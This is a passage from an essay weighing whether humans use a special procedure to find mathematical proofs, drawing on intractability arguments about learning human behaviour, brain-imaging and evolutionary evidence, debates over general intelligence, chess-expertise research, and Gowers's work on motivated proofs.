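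Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning and claim that it is intractable. In practice, this means the work required grows explosively with n, just as the work of a blind search for a proof grows with the proof's length.

The proof relies on another task, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The solver receives examples that each consist of a string of bits and a one-bit label. It is guaranteed that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to say which. This is hard because a short program can produce labels that look random, as a good cipher does for anyone who lacks the key.

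Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each string as a "situation" and its label as the "behaviour", and run the method on the examples.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program that scores best.
4. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

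The method will probably find a program that does better than chance in one of its runs if a perfect program exists, and it has nothing to find if none exists. Dr. Ingenia could therefore use it to quickly solve a task that has no fast solution, so her method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that goes wrong in exponentially many situations, however human it appears. They extend this to individual capacities such as language and reasoning, arguing that if engineers could build these capacities separately and combine them quickly, they would have a fast method for building the whole.

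The reduction's weak point is its first step. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, observes that the strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. The reduction works only if Dr. Ingenia's method can handle all these sources, including ciphers, but she was supposed to need a method only for human behaviour. The proof therefore leaves open whether a fast method could learn human behaviour. It shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

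Guerzhoy supports this by applying the same proof to other tasks. If the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, replace human behaviour, the same mathematics implies that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs. But neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The proof would also imply that no machine can feasibly learn to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than a fixed level.

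Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, since they gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data and other advantages. But they also replaced human behaviour with every source that a computer can sample quickly, which may have made her task far harder. Human behaviour is highly structured (chess players make legal moves, for instance), and a learner whose inductive bias suits that structure might need little search. Convolution gave early image networks a bias of this kind.

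One might try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out algorithms, including ones that produce unlearnable output. Guerzhoy replies that people usually do this with pencil and paper, and data that include their working may be much easier to learn from. If the data leave out a secret key that the person used, prediction is obviously impossible, but that shows nothing interesting about minds. He adds that people may only carry out algorithms close to known ones, whose code could be in the training data. He claims only that it is still an open question whether human behaviour is learnable.

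Two further facts count against the wider conclusion. First, language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, which is all the theorem's definition of success requires for that part of human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that the apparent likeness to humans disappears under rigorous tests, but a system can fail a rigorous test and still beat chance. Second, children learn to behave like the people around them within a few years. Inborn biases help them do so, but Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including learning with the same biases.

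The dispute continues, and in 2026 van Rooij and Guest restated the result in an article warning psychologists against treating AI systems as stand-ins for human minds. Guerzhoy's objection would no longer apply if someone mathematically defined the distribution of human behaviour and proved that this particular distribution is hard to learn.

### What would follow if the arguments were sound

If Lucas and Penrose were right, no program could match an idealised mathematician across all of arithmetic. But the statements that only the mathematician could prove might all be ones that no real mathematician would ever care about, and a machine could still prove every theorem in the journals.

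If correct, Deutsch's argument would come closest to establishing that humans have a special algorithm, which an ordinary computer could run once somebody had found it. Evidence about how machines reach their results could therefore do more to support or undermine his argument than the others.

Even if the intractability theorem applied to human behaviour, it would rule out only learning to act like a person from examples of what people do. It would not limit a machine that does mathematics differently from people, as AlphaProof does.

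## Evidence from evolution and the brain for a special human procedure

If people have a special procedure for mathematics, it came from evolution, from other people or from their own experience. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, was convinced that natural selection could not have produced it.

### Wallace's puzzle

Natural selection preserves what helps a creature survive now, and it can't build an organ before it is needed. In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), Wallace argued that the human brain seemed to be such an organ, "prepared in advance" for civilisation. A gorilla's brain had a volume of about 30 cubic inches, while the averages for human populations in his sources ranged from 77 to 94. The few prehistoric skulls then known were hardly smaller. He thought that hunter-gatherers needed little more forethought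 than wolves or foxes, so a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's should have been enough for them.

In *Darwinism Applied to Man* (1889), Wallace asked how each improvement in mathematical ability could have affected who lived and who died, and he found no way that it could. He credited the Greeks' victory over the Persians to training and self-sacrifice, not to their few mathematicians. He also argued that traits under selection stay close to the average, varying by about a fifth either way by his estimate. By contrast, he thought that fewer than one person in a hundred had real mathematical ability, and that the best were at least a hundred times better than ordinary people. He concluded that the faculty must have "some altogether distinct cause", which he looked for in a spiritual world.

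Wallace's picture of hunter-gatherers was badly wrong. He relied on travellers' reports and the racial rankings of his day, and judged people's reasoning largely by how far they could count. Some of his own evidence went against this picture. He noted that military bands formed by European instructors in many parts of the world played modern music well, and he took this as a sign of latent musical ability in peoples who had never had such music.

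Wallace's argument from variation also fails. The best chess players beat beginners every time, yet nobody supposes that evolution selected people for chess. Wide gaps are normal in a skill that some people practise for years and others never take up. He was probably right that selection never favoured mathematics as such, but an ability that evolved for one purpose can be useful for another.

### Old circuits, new knowledge

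The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls this reuse "neuronal recycling". Dehaene (2017) argues that advanced mathematics takes over brain areas that originally dealt with time, number and space. Reading is a clear precedent. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for a reading organ to have evolved, but in people who learn to read, part of the visual cortex comes to respond strongly to strings of letters. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke adds that language lets people combine these old systems and go beyond the limits of each.

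Recycling explains where the brain circuits for mathematics came from, but not why mathematics flourished only in the last few centuries. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers an answer in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which attributes much of human ability to cumulative culture. People learn methods from their predecessors, improve some of them and pass them on, so a child inherits techniques that nobody could have invented alone. Decimal notation is a good example. Wallace pointed out that the Romans would have written 1888 as MDCCCLXXXVIII, and that serious arithmetic became possible only with decimals. He thought the notation released an existing faculty, whereas on Henrich's view such tools make up a large part of the faculty.

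If the procedures that make mathematicians effective are mostly cultural inventions, machines can learn from the textbooks and published proofs that record many of them. But culture can't be the full explanation, because chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn algebra. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) found that two-year-old children and chimpanzees scored similarly on problems about space, quantity and causes, but the children were far better at learning from others. A small inherited advantage in social learning could therefore have had enormous effects.

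In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec explained why abstract reasoning might seem harder than it is. Evolution has improved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people find them effortless. Moravec thought abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and argued that we find it difficult because we are still bad at it. *General intelligence*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, makes the similar point that people learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively much easier.

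If Moravec is right, evolution has had little time to build an elaborate procedure for mathematics, so there may not be much for machines to copy. His argument fitted the machines of his day well, which could play draughts but not cross a cluttered room. It fits later history less well, because neural networks learned to classify photographs in 2012, twelve years before AlphaProof solved Olympiad problems. The evolutionary age of a skill therefore does not reliably predict when machines will acquire it, partly because labelled photographs were plentiful long before formal proofs were.

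### Is the human brain just a bigger primate brain?

Wallace had to compare brains by volume. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to count brain cells by dissolving the tissue into a uniform soup and counting the nuclei in samples. Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2009) used this method on the brains of four men and found an average of 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. In other primates, the number of neurons grows roughly in proportion to brain size. That relationship predicts about 93 billion neurons for a primate brain as large as ours, so by this measure the human brain is an ordinary, though large, primate brain.

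The type of brain matters as well as the size. Rodent neurons get bigger as rodent brains do, so Herculano-Houzel estimates that a rodent would need a brain of about 35 kilograms to have as many neurons as a person. An African elephant has three times as many neurons as we do, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Its cortex has about a third as many neurons as ours.

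The number of cortical neurons can't fully explain human creativity and advanced mathematics. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as people have. Whales may lack advanced mathematics only because they have no hands and no writing, but differences in brain wiring and development could matter too.

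There is evidence that the brain's wiring and development both changed in our ancestors. Rilling and colleagues (2008) compared a bundle of fibres that links the frontal and temporal lobes in people, chimpanzees and macaques, and found that its branch into the temporal lobe is much larger in people. Miller and colleagues (2012) found that nerve fibres in the cortex continue to gain insulation into early adulthood in people, whereas this process is largely complete by sexual maturity in chimpanzees, so experience can shape human brains for longer. Han and colleagues (2013) transplanted human glial progenitors, which develop into the brain's support cells, into newborn mice. As adults, these mice learned several tasks faster than untreated mice, so the properties of cells can matter as well as their number.

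None of these changes looks like a procedure for mathematics. More neurons, better connections and a longer childhood would all help a general learner.

### Where mathematicians think

The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that mathematical ability is an abstraction from language. If he is right, the special procedure could be the ability to build sentences inside other sentences without limit, since only people have full language. Many mathematicians say they don't think in words, but introspection is weak evidence against his proposal.

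In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) tested the idea by scanning 15 professional mathematicians and 15 academics of equal standing from other fields. Each participant heard a statement, thought for four seconds and classified it as true, false or meaningless. The mathematical statements came from analysis, algebra, topology and geometry, and included "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant." The others covered general knowledge, such as whether debtors in ancient Greece became slaves.

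The mathematicians judged about 64 per cent of both kinds of statement correctly. The other academics did equally well on general knowledge but scored 37 per cent on mathematics, where guessing would give 33. When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose on both sides of the brain in three main regions: the intraparietal sulci (grooves towards the top of the brain), the lower temporal lobes and parts of the prefrontal cortex. All four branches of mathematics produced this pattern. The same regions responded to simple arithmetic and to the sight of numerals, and this overlap remained after the researchers excluded every statement that referred indirectly to numbers.

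The language areas responded while people listened to the statements, but no more to mathematics than to general knowledge, and sometimes less. Difficulty could not explain the pattern, because mathematical statements that the mathematicians found easy still activated the mathematical regions more than general-knowledge statements they found hard.

Amalric and Dehaene (2019), in *A distinct cortical network for mathematical knowledge in the human brain*, repeated the experiment with 14 mathematicians and much simpler facts, including formulas they knew by heart. The same regions responded. Statements about geometry also produced extra activity in the language areas, but those sentences had more complicated grammar, and the activity followed the grammar rather than the mathematical content.

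More recent work extends the result from mathematics to logic. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, combined brain scans with tests of people who had lost much of their language. The scans covered 29 healthy adults, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*. MIT's *Separating logic and language* reports that the language areas weren't involved in logical reasoning, and that people with severe language impairments could still do well on logical tasks. The second finding is stronger evidence that reasoning can continue without language, because a scan shows only which areas are active.

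However, these people had language when they learned to reason. Amalric and Dehaene allow that words and symbols may help people build mathematical concepts and then no longer be needed, so Spelke's proposal could still be right.

*A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* (2025), a preprint, describes another candidate for a special mechanism, a set of frontal areas that support formal reasoning. These areas are separate from the language network and from the "multiple demand" network, which responds to many kinds of difficult task and is associated by many researchers with fluid intelligence. If the finding holds up, some brain tissue is specialised for formal reasoning, but learning can produce such specialisation, as it does in the letter-reading area.

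It is also unclear what causes the differences between mathematicians and other people. *Resting-State Functional Connectivity in Mathematical Expertise* (2021) describes a program that could tell mathematicians from others with up to 91 per cent accuracy, using brain scans taken at rest. Such a comparison can't establish whether the differences existed before the training or resulted from it. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari raised the same problem about the 2016 study and suggested teaching advanced mathematics to non-mathematicians and observing what changes.

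The location of brain activity can test whether two abilities share machinery, so it counts against the claim that mathematicians reason with the circuits for grammar. But in Marr's terms, it is evidence about hardware, not procedure. We could not tell from a map of the warm spots on a laptop's chip whether the laptop was searching a directory name by name or by repeated halving. The experiments also measured quick judgements about statements and did not require participants to find a proof, which is where a special procedure would be most useful.

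Kean suggests that the separation between language and logic in the brain may help explain why language models reason well in some cases and fail in others. That is possible, but a model trained on text could also develop separate machinery for logic, so we can't conclude from the brain data alone that such models lack anything.

### Squares, baboons and crows

Patterns of errors can sometimes identify a procedure, which scans can't do. In *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons*, Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues (2021) gave people and baboons the same puzzle. Six four-sided figures appeared on a screen. Five had the same shape but differed in size and rotation, and the sixth had one corner out of place. The researchers used eleven basic shapes, from the square to a figure with no right angles, parallel sides or equal sides, and always moved the corner by the same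 relative distance.

People found the odd one out much more easily when the shapes were regular. This was true of French adults, French kindergarten children and Himba adults in Namibia who had little or no schooling. Baboons learned the task, but regularity didn't help them even after long training.

The researchers then tried to reproduce both patterns on a computer. Convolutional networks trained on photographs made errors like those of the baboons. A symbolic model fitted people's results better. It listed each figure's exact properties, such as which sides were parallel and which angles were equal, and selected the figure whose list was different.

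In *Symbols and mental programs*, Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues (2022) build on results like these to propose a general theory that people have several internal "languages of thought", for shapes, music, mathematics and so on, in which a few basic symbols combine into short programs. A square is easy to encode because its program is short: draw a line, turn through a right angle, and repeat both steps three times. An irregular figure needs a separate instruction for every side and angle. On this theory, the special human ingredient is a preference, absent in other primates, for short symbolic programs. Levin's universal search relies on a similar preference.

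This is the clearest proposal anyone has made for a human-only procedure, and it led to the prediction that ordinary neural networks would not show the human pattern. Campbell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*. They found that larger networks trained on far more images were more sensitive to regularity, much as people are, even though nobody had given the networks a symbolic language for geometry.

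Defenders of the symbolic theory can point out that people took or made the training images. Photographs are full of doors, windows and printed pages, and they tend to show what people find worth looking at. The networks may therefore have acquired a human preference from these images, but they would still have learned it by ordinary training. The experiment also doesn't show what happens in human heads, because a network and a symbolic program can produce the same errors in different ways.

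Later brain recordings narrowed the gap further. *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* (Sablé-Meyer et al., 2025) found that convolutional networks could account for the brain's early responses to shapes but not for the later ones in parietal and frontal areas. Both a list of geometric properties and a more advanced type of network, the vision transformer, could account for the later responses.

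Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025) challenged the claim that only humans have the ability. In *Crows recognize geometric regularity*, they trained two carrion crows to peck at the odd one out among six shapes, then showed them four-sided figures. Like people, the crows did better with regular shapes. Two birds are a small sample, and the crows may have used symmetry or some other visual cue rather than a mental program. But the same objection applies to people, because the main evidence that they used a mental program was that they did better with regular shapes. The difference between people and baboons still needs an explanation, but sensitivity to regular shapes can no longer be treated as uniquely human.

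### One core algorithm or a learner that grew

Geometry is only one of the things people do better than apes. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for his warnings about advanced AI, has long argued that evolution found something that improved human thinking in general. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he pointed to how much more we can do than chimpanzees, despite the short time and modest growth in brain size that separate us from our common ancestor.

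*General intelligence* points out that evolution didn't prepare us separately for proving Fermat's Last Theorem and for sending probes to Mars, yet the same species does both. It argues that such different tasks must therefore have mental work in common, and that our ancestors must have become better at that work. It says they could have done so through some combination of new algorithms, better versions of old ones and larger brains.

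Thane Ruthenis, who says he doesn't speak for Yudkowsky, took a stronger position in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). He argued that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't. He compared general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the computational universality in Deutsch's argument. A machine that just misses Turing-completeness is far more limited than one that has it. Similarly, he thinks a mind either can form and use new abstractions of any kind or is confined to those it already has.

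Ruthenis used an example to explain why language models might lack this ability. A model told that the invented word "vulpnftj" stands for −1 answers 2 when asked for 3 plus vulpnftj. He suggested that the model has a ready-made routine for variables and puts the new word into an empty slot. He thought that more impressive performances worked the same way, with larger and more abstract routines. On this account, the model gets its routines from training and can't create new ones afterward.

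Machines should therefore cross a sharp threshold. Until training produces the general mechanism, each improvement adds more routines, and progress in one field does little for fields that need different ones. After that, the system can make whatever routines it needs, so it should improve in many fields at once. Ruthenis expected the jump to be large because developers would already be using far more computing power than a minimal general intelligence requires. He also expected systems below the threshold to be useless for real research.

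The analogy has the same weakness as Deutsch's appeal to universality, since every laptop is Turing-complete. Ruthenis also accepts that a general mechanism could start out weak, and he warned that people might not notice it, which makes the theory hard to test. Machine proofs of open problems seem to contradict his prediction about research, but he could reply that the systems have already crossed the threshold.

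Jacob Cannell defends the opposite view in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). He thinks the cortex is a general learner that starts with few specific skills, that mice have all its main components, and that people have more of it. Some of his evidence comes from animals with altered wiring, such as newborn ferrets in which Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes into the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That part developed cells that responded to the orientation of lines, as cells in visual cortex do.

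Cannell attributes the sudden rise of humans to language and culture. Once people could pass on what they had learned, each person could draw on the experience of many generations instead of one lifetime. He thinks this transition can happen only once. Machines that train on human writing already benefit from it, so he expects their abilities to grow with the amount of computation and data and sees no reason for a second jump.

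Neuron counts fit Cannell's view well, and so does the intelligence of crows, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago and whose brains lack the layered cortex of mammals. If considerable general ability evolved at least twice in such different brains, it probably doesn't depend on one lucky design. The changes in wiring and development mean that Yudkowsky could still be partly right. The two views can also be combined. Ruthenis accepts that brains learn most of their procedures, and he thinks a large enough learner can acquire general reasoning as one of them.

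Small improvements can produce a sudden jump in what machines can do, so such a jump would not settle the dispute. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and any wrong step ruins it. A solver that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes fewer than 1 per cent of such proofs. At 99 per cent it completes 37 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it completes 90 per cent. Someone who saw only the finished proofs might conclude that the solver had acquired a new ability, when it had only become more reliable at what it already did. Better evidence for a core algorithm would be a single change to a system's internal workings that improved its performance in many unrelated fields at once.

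## How mathematicians and chess players keep their searches small

A typical position in the middle of a chess game allows about 35 legal moves, so considering every possibility for the next three moves on each side would mean examining almost two billion sequences. Nobody does this, and psychologists have studied what players do instead since the 1940s. They know more about how players choose moves than anyone knows about how mathematicians find proofs, because games supply thousands of comparable decisions and a clear measure of skill.

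### What strong players see

Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master, asked players to think aloud while they chose a move in an unfamiliar position. His subjects included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. In the position he analysed most fully, five grandmasters mentioned about 35 moves each, counting replies and replies to replies. Five weaker but still expert players mentioned about 31 each. In both groups, the longest line a player considered was about seven turns deep on average. The grandmasters still chose better moves, so a larger search could hardly explain their advantage.

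Memory separated the groups much better. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, gave a master, a good club player and a beginner five seconds to look at a position with about 25 pieces, then asked them to rebuild it. When the position came from a real game, the master put about 16 pieces in the right place at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scrambled at random, all three players placed only a few correctly. The master's better memory was therefore specific to positions that make sense.

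The players put the pieces back in quick bursts with pauses in between, and pieces from the same burst were usually related, for example because one defended another. Chase and Simon concluded that players store familiar groups of pieces as single units, which they called chunks. According to *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, a chunk usually contains three or four pieces, and players link it in memory with typical moves, so recognising the chunk brings those moves to mind. If this is right, a master's chunks work as a huge set of learned heuristics. Simon later estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks.

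Three players are a very small sample. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled 13 studies and found that strong players do remember random positions slightly better than weak ones. This is consistent with the theory, because a random position contains a few familiar groups by chance. The more serious problem is that memory tests don't show how players choose moves.

### Separating depth from judgement

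A player who finds a good move may have looked further ahead than her opponent or may have judged the same positions better. Chess is too complicated for researchers to separate these two explanations reliably, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is still far too large to search completely, with about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, which used the same game.

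Van Opheusden and colleagues wrote a program that chooses moves the way they thought people do. It scores a position by adding up simple features, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. It then extends the most promising line by one move, scores the results, drops the moves that look much worse than the best one, and repeats these steps until it plays a move. It also overlooks some features at random, as people do. The researchers adjusted the program's settings until its moves resembled those of a particular player. Shallow planning and poor scoring lead to different mistakes, so the fitted settings give separate estimates of how far ahead the player looks and how well she judges positions.

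Better players planned deeper, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app. They also remembered the features of a position more accurately, as Chase and Simon would have expected. The estimates of depth depend on the model. But the model also predicted how long people took and where they looked, so it is more credible than one that only reproduced their moves.

This contradicts the simplest reading of de Groot, that experts merely see better. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) treats the result as a contribution to a long-running argument over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The choice of game may matter, because a board with one type of piece offers fewer patterns to learn than chess does, so looking ahead may account for more of the difference between players.

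Beginners search even less than experts. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented or adapted 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants. They asked 238 people to estimate, from the rules and a picture of the empty board, how likely each game was to end in a draw and how likely the first player was to win. The model that best matched the answers simulates about six plays of the game, looking only one step ahead and giving higher scores to moves that advance the player's own line or block the opponent's. It accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in people's estimates, about as much as any model could given how much people disagreed. A version that planned about five steps ahead with a more sophisticated scoring rule accounted for only 65 per cent, although it evaluated some 500 times as many positions.

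People's estimates were also reasonable. In the 78 games for which Collins and colleagues could work out the correct values, those values accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in the estimates. A person can therefore judge a new problem fairly well just by understanding the goal, with hardly any search and no relevant chunks. Practice then deepens the search, but a search five steps deep is still tiny. The first five moves on an empty four-by-nine board can be played in 45 million ways, while models of expert play evaluate at most thousands of positions.

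### Why anyone can find a proof

Unlike chess, mathematics has no fixed board, yet mathematicians regularly find long proofs. The theory of computation suggests that this should be hopeless. Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Limiting the length of the proof doesn't help much. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. If they are right, no practical algorithm can tell in general whether a statement has a proof within a given length. In *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*, Gowers asked how mathematicians find proofs despite these limits.

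His broad answer in that 2022 announcement was that mathematicians don't attempt the general problem. They consider only a tiny fraction of the statements they could write down, and the proofs they find have much more structure than the definition of a proof requires. There may be short, true statements whose only proofs are long and follow no idea, and nobody will ever find those proofs. He wanted to know what makes the other proofs findable, and how people prune the search tree so severely that they rarely have to backtrack.

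He suspects that each step in such a proof is "motivated", meaning that the state of the problem suggests it, rather than pulled like a rabbit out of a hat. *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?* (Gowers, 2022) gives a clear example of a rabbit, which is a step that introduces an expression in no sense already present in the problem. In the proof that there is always a prime larger than n, a solver can reach the number n! + 1 by fairly natural steps, even though it looks like a rabbit. We want a prime larger than n, so it would be enough to find a number that no prime up to n divides. We don't know such a number, but we can easily write down one that all of them divide, namely n!. Adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of these primes, so none of them divides it. This may not be how anyone first thought of the proof, but it shows that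 a solver need not have picked n! + 1 out of infinitely many expressions.

Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013), in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*, give an example that contrasts this kind of reasoning with a program's. Put in terms of fractions, the example concerns a set S that doesn't contain zero and contains x/y whenever it contains x and y. The problem is to show that if b is in S, so is 1/b. A program from the 1970s worked backwards, looking for x and y in S with x/y = 1/b. It tried b for both, tested whether b/b = 1/b on a small example, found it false and went back. A person may notice that b is the only thing we know to be in S, so we can apply the assumption about x/y in only one way, which shows that b/b, or 1, is in S. Now S contains both 1 and b, so it contains 1/b. Ganesalingam and Gowers draw the general rule that if an assumption looks essential and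 there is only one way to apply it, you should apply it, even if you can't see how it will help.

The 1970s program wasted very little time on its wrong guess, but Gowers still objects, because a search that is harmless in a small problem becomes unmanageable inside a large one. Difficult problems raise further problems, which raise others in turn, so the number of ideas to try multiplies at every level. He therefore doesn't want programs to search through options that no mathematician would consider, even when the computer has time to, because the programmer would then never learn how people avoid them.

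The argument holds only if the program can't reject an idea until it has dealt with all the problems the idea raises. If it can reject most ideas quickly, or prove a lemma once and store it, as in the 20-step example, large searches can be combined. People seem to have quick ways of rejecting ideas. For example, Ganesalingam and Gowers mention the working assumption that a simple general statement is almost certainly false unless it is obviously true. A trained network that estimates how promising a step is could also be used to reject ideas quickly. The argument therefore shows that a solver needs good pruning at every level, but not that it must prune as humans do.

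They also accept that some theorems need brute force. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for six decades, after eight days of computing. Nothing about the early steps of that proof indicated that they would be useful. By contrast, people find most of their proofs by guessing an intermediate statement, working out why it fails, and using the reason to make a better guess.

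### A program without backtracking

Ganesalingam and Gowers built their program to do only what a good mathematician would do. The user gives it assumptions and a target in a simple notation, and it has a small library of definitions and standard facts. It has 27 types of move ranked in a fixed order. At each step it makes the first move on the list that it can, and it never backtracks.

The program tries safe moves before risky ones. It starts by deleting assumptions that it has used up and splitting compound statements into their parts. Next it tries to draw conclusions from the statements it already has, and after that to work backwards from the target. It can work backwards only if this leaves at most one new thing to prove, a restriction meant to keep the search from growing explosively. As a last resort it uses a placeholder for an object it needs, continues the proof and works out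 what the object has to be like.

One of its proofs concerns a function f that never gives the same output for two different inputs. The task is to show that anything in both f(A) and f(B), the sets of outputs from the inputs in A and in B, is also in f(A ∩ B), where A ∩ B contains what A and B have in common. The program reasons like this:

1. Let x be in both f(A) and f(B).
2. Then some y in A has f(y) = x, and some z in B has f(z) = x.
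3. Since f never repeats an output, y = z.
4. We need something that is in both A and B and that f turns into x. By step 3, y is in both, so we can take y.

The program has no need to guess in step 4, because y is already there when it needs an object.

To test the write-ups, Gowers posted proofs of five theorems on his blog, each in three versions, one by an undergraduate, one by a doctoral student and one by the program. He asked readers to comment on the style without telling them that a computer had written any of them, and nobody suspected it. For most of the theorems, readers preferred the human versions. He then told readers that one version of each proof was by a program and asked them to pick it out. At least 300 people voted on each theorem. About half chose correctly, where guessing would give a third, and only about half of those said they were sure. The program's versions were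 easier to spot because nearly all of them ended with "we are done", which many readers noticed.

The readers were judging prose, which a program could write well even if it had found the proof by massive search. Ganesalingam and Gowers ruled this out by making their program report its actual steps in order. A bigger limitation is that they attempted only routine problems, which they defined as those a good mathematician typically solves without backtracking. The program shows that simple, explicit rules can solve some routine problems without search, but not how people prune their searches when a problem is difficult. Even on routine problems, the rules sometimes failed. When asked to prove a standard fact about groups, the program could make pointless deductions that would never occur to a person.

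### From a program to a database

In a 2017 talk, *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?*, Gowers predicted that computers would probably surpass people at finding proofs within a few decades. Five years later, a grant from the Astera Institute let him set up a group in Cambridge to study the question using what he called good old-fashioned AI, which meant working out how people do something and then programming it. He hoped that within a few years programs would be useful at the level of a first-year undergraduate.

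*Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (2022), a reply that appeared the same day, argues that the human procedure for finding proofs is probably too complicated for anyone to write down, as the procedures for vision and Go seem to be. If it were simple enough, teachers would already have discovered much of it, since teaching it directly would be the best way to teach mathematics. Textbooks on how to prove things offer useful general advice, but students then have to do a lot of exercises. Like Sutton's argument, this counts against writing the procedure by hand but not against having a machine learn it.

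The project has since moved in that direction. Gowers announced a plan in September 2025, in *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, to collect proofs that show where their ideas come from and to train AI systems on them. Contributors will build each proof through an interface that doesn't let them type. They can select expressions already on the screen, choose from short menus and accept obvious suggestions, so anyone who needs a clever object has to build it in small steps. Gowers aimed for about 1,000 proofs within two years.

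The interface needs some way to decide what is obvious. If a function is continuous and the goal is to show that it takes the value 1 somewhere, a mathematician immediately thinks of the intermediate value theorem, which says that a continuous function can't skip values. Gowers couldn't easily define this kind of obviousness, so as a rule of thumb he counted a result as obvious if it was among the first things ChatGPT suggested. This is a sensible engineering choice, but it means a learned system now supplies part of what the project set out to explain, which is the ability to think of the right fact without going through all the others.

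By March 2026 the group had a working prototype, built mainly by Anand Tadipatri. The abstract of Gowers's talk *Towards a database of motivated proofs* (2026) describes it as very preliminary and missing many features it will need. So the project has not yet shown that its moves can generate difficult proofs, or that training on such proofs helps a machine. Gowers still takes human pruning seriously, and in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) he suggests that people may keep an advantage for a while on problems whose search trees are especially deep and bushy.

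### Is human search really small?

Much of the evidence from mathematics comes from what mathematicians say about their own thinking, and people are bad at reporting where their ideas come from. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once, and asked people to tie them together. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as if by accident and set it moving. Many then solved the problem quickly, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint when he asked how they had done it. Gowers himself compares the origin of an idea to a dream that fades within seconds.

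People might therefore search much more than they realise. But if each step of a 20-step proof offered ten options, a mathematician who unconsciously tested a million complete proofs every second for a working year of 2,000 hours would still cover less than a ten-millionth of the possibilities. Unconscious search could make reports of "a few ideas" badly wrong, but it couldn't replace pruning. The evidence for board games depends less on introspection, because van Opheusden and colleagues worked from moves, timing and eye movements. Nobody has comparable measurements for research mathematics.

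Published proofs also leave out the failed attempts, which makes the search look smaller than it was. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years before he announced a proof in 1993, and then needed another year to repair a gap in it. The best evidence of what gets left out comes from a proof worked out entirely in public. In 2009 Gowers invited anyone to use the comments on his blog to help find a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantial comments, including many ideas that led nowhere. Counting the failures may thus raise the size of a human search from a few ideas to hundreds or thousands, which is still far below the millions of variants that AlphaProof generated for a single hard Olympiad problem.

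The mathematical community also searches in parallel and over generations. Many people attempt a famous problem, and we hear mostly about the one who succeeds. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, and other problems remain unsolved, so the theorems in textbooks are a misleading measure of human efficiency. Still, the total number of attempts is small compared with the size of the tree. If 100,000 mathematicians had each tried ten complete proofs a day for a century, they would have made fewer than 40 billion attempts, less than a billionth of the possibilities in the 20-step example.

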